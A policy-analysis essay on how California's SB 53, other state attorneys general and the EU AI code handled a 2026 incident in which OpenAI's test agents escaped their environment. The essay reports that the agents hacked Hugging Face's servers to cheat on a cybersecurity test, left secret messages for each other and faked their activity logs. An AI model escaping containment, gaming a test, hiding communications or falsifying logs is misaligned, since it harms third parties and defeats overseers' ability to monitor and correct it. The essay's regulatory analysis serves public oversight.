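In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat on a cybersecurity test.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in does not fit most of them well.

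| Kind of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No, the agents attacked another company's servers, and there are no reports of injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there are no reports of injuries |
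| A model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The clause on deception is harder to apply. The agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably didn't apply. The question is then whether the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Officials could reasonably have decided that stealing the answers to a test did not. They could also have treated hundreds of agents coordinating an attack and hiding what they did as exactly the kind of warning the clause was meant to cover. Neither official explained the office's view of this clause in the remarks Mission Local reported.

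Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) pointed out that SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. OpenAI's next summary for the state should therefore probably have covered what its agents did in the break-in. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

### Who told whom

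| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
| August | A coalition of 15 states demands answers from OpenAI |
| September | Bonta announces an investigation and serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
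| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack days later. OpenAI's own monitoring should have detected the loss of control. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also announced the intrusion itself.

A stricter reporting rule would probably not have informed the public sooner in this case. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's announcement. Reporting duties matter more when neither the developer nor the victim goes public. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, according to Mission Local.

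METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations to which OpenAI gave access, wrote the most detailed outside account of the break-in. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now general counsel of Encode, thought they did a good job but noted that they said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures".

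OpenAI asked for those limits, and the researchers had no legal right of access, so they probably could not have investigated at all without accepting them. The episode therefore supports the criticism of voluntary testing better than the charge of solutionism, though a critic could still cite it as another case of safety researchers studying the model and ignoring the company.

### A lawsuit under older laws

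Bonta could act without an incident report. His September subpoena covered other cybersecurity incidents as well as the break-in, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When he sued in November, he relied on two laws that long predate SB 53, California's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisances. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists those two laws.

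Some of his allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. That law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Matching a single maximum fine under SB 53 would take

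$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400 violations.

The older laws probably appealed to Bonta because they let a judge order a company to change how it works. He wants a court to order such changes at OpenAI and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He may also have doubted that he could prove a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

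OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint alleges instead that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

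If the complaint is accurate, California's attorney general still lacked basic facts four months after the break-in. The state might have learned them earlier if it had the right to inspect the company routinely. SB 53 gives it no such right, and officials issue a subpoena only after they have a reason to be suspicious.

Other states also used their general powers. Pennsylvania joined the August coalition, its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware.

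In this case, SB 53 seems to have added little to California's existing powers. It may still help Bonta indirectly, because prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with the commitments it has published.

### The same incident in Europe

The EU code has a lower threshold for reporting. Its signatories, including OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could argue that this rule covers thefts of its own models, not attacks by its agents on others. It could also argue that the AI Act regulates models on the European market, while at least one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. That argument would be weaker if the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe.

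If the duty applied and OpenAI knew about its agents' part by 21 July, its first report was due by 26 July and an update four weeks later, on 23 August. The Commission gained its enforcement powers between those dates, so it could not have fined OpenAI in July for not reporting, but it could have demanded answers by the time the update was due.

The Commission's powers go well beyond California's. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €500 million, the two limits are equal:

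0.03 × €500 million = €15 million.

Under SB 53, a company of similar size would face at most about 0.2 percent per violation.

It is much harder to tell how the Commission has used these powers. Under the code, incident reports go to the AI Office and no one has to publish them, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that OpenAI failed to report the break-in or that officials ignored it. The code's chairs had worried about the AI Office's staffing, and the office can make little use of its right to test models without people who can test them. Outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is negotiating in private or lacks the staff to act.

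### What California still has to build

The Carnegie Endowment presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench bad practices, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious dangers. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

The break-in suggests that California's "trust but verify" approach has so far involved much more trust than verification. The Carnegie Endowment's list of unfinished work supports this. California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Officials also have to decide which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports by importance. The Carnegie Endowment expects these early decisions to shape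 how California manages the risks for years.

Most of this work would help officials obtain and judge evidence. That fits the broader-means reading, though someone who wanted only better safeguards would also want to know when those safeguards fail.

The 13 writers were not neutral judges of the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had worked on the 2025 report that recommended the approach to California. Two other writers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one from Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair of the EU code. Since finishing their work on the study, two writers have joined Coefficient Giving, the safety community's main funder, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, a company that SB 53 regulates.

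The same few people keep moving between the organisations that propose, fund, implement and obey these rules, so the study may not be independent confirmation that the approach works. It is better evidence that people in and around the safety community are interested in how the law works in practice. They spent time on questions such as how an emergency agency should sort its reports, which would be strange if the law had been only a way to spread tests.

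### The return of ideas from SB 1047

The break-in revived several proposals that California had dropped. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face case but would not cover an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems, which the state alleges also happened. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

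Newsom also changed his position. In September he signed laws to set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. He then ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside checks, a shutdown capability and reports on more kinds of incident, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The agencies consulted four outside experts and published their proposals in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several that would change who can see or control what companies do:

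- Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- The state would license auditors, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Officials could limit the use of AI to design AI.
- Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model.

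UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The proposal would go further than SB 1047, which left such orders to judges. It is not yet law, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

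Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich among the four experts. Nelson had criticised the technical agenda for AI safety before the Bletchley summit, and Reich is a former adviser to the US institute. Advising a panel doesn't mean endorsing every proposal, but shutdown powers and outside testing evidently appeal to people well outside the group that critics call solutionist, perhaps because the state would hold the powers.

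Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's March 2024 version required companies to report critical failures of their controls. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Calvin told Mission Local that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring more precautions, but nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw that let the agents out. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thought federal regulation would be better.

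### The federal challenge

President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order put political pressure on states, but a president can't repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission had suggested that it might use its own authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

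SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and California was planning to strengthen it. Congress had passed no general AI law to replace it. If Congress does pass one, Bonta's reliance on older laws may give him some protection, because rules on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to all kinds of businesses, and a federal ban on state AI rules might not cover them.

The companies' position has also shifted. OpenAI now hopes that compatible state laws will become the basis of a national standard, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws. A national standard could be stricter or weaker than SB 53, and until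 there is a draft text, it is largely unclear how strict a standard the companies would support.

### What safety groups did next

After SB 53 passed, safety groups kept working on what governments know and what they can afford. If the vehicle reading were right, they should have had little interest in the law by then, since the largest developers already had tests and frameworks. The Future of Life Institute tracks how companies report serious incidents to governments and still grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank at most on the edge of the safety community, asked Congress to give the American testing centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its $10 million budget. It also wanted the centre to advise senior officials directly.

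Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a brief on how companies should describe their models' intended behaviour under the EU code. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the code, and three colleagues studied how often companies delay or withhold new models in the EU and Britain. Delays are a possible drawback of regulation, and someone who wanted the code adopted regardless of its effects would have had little reason to look for them.

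In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. The three had written the first American laws on frontier AI, but those laws were not enough, and the lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They did not want the voluntary pact to replace government action.

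The incidents of 2026 explain some of this activity, since even an advocate who cared only about technical safeguards would demand tougher enforcement after watching OpenAI's safeguards fail. The debate over who appoints auditors is more informative. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want the companies to keep working with them. METR faces this pressure too. If the state assigned auditors, as it might under the November proposals, METR could run the same tests, but the companies would no longer decide whether to invite it back.
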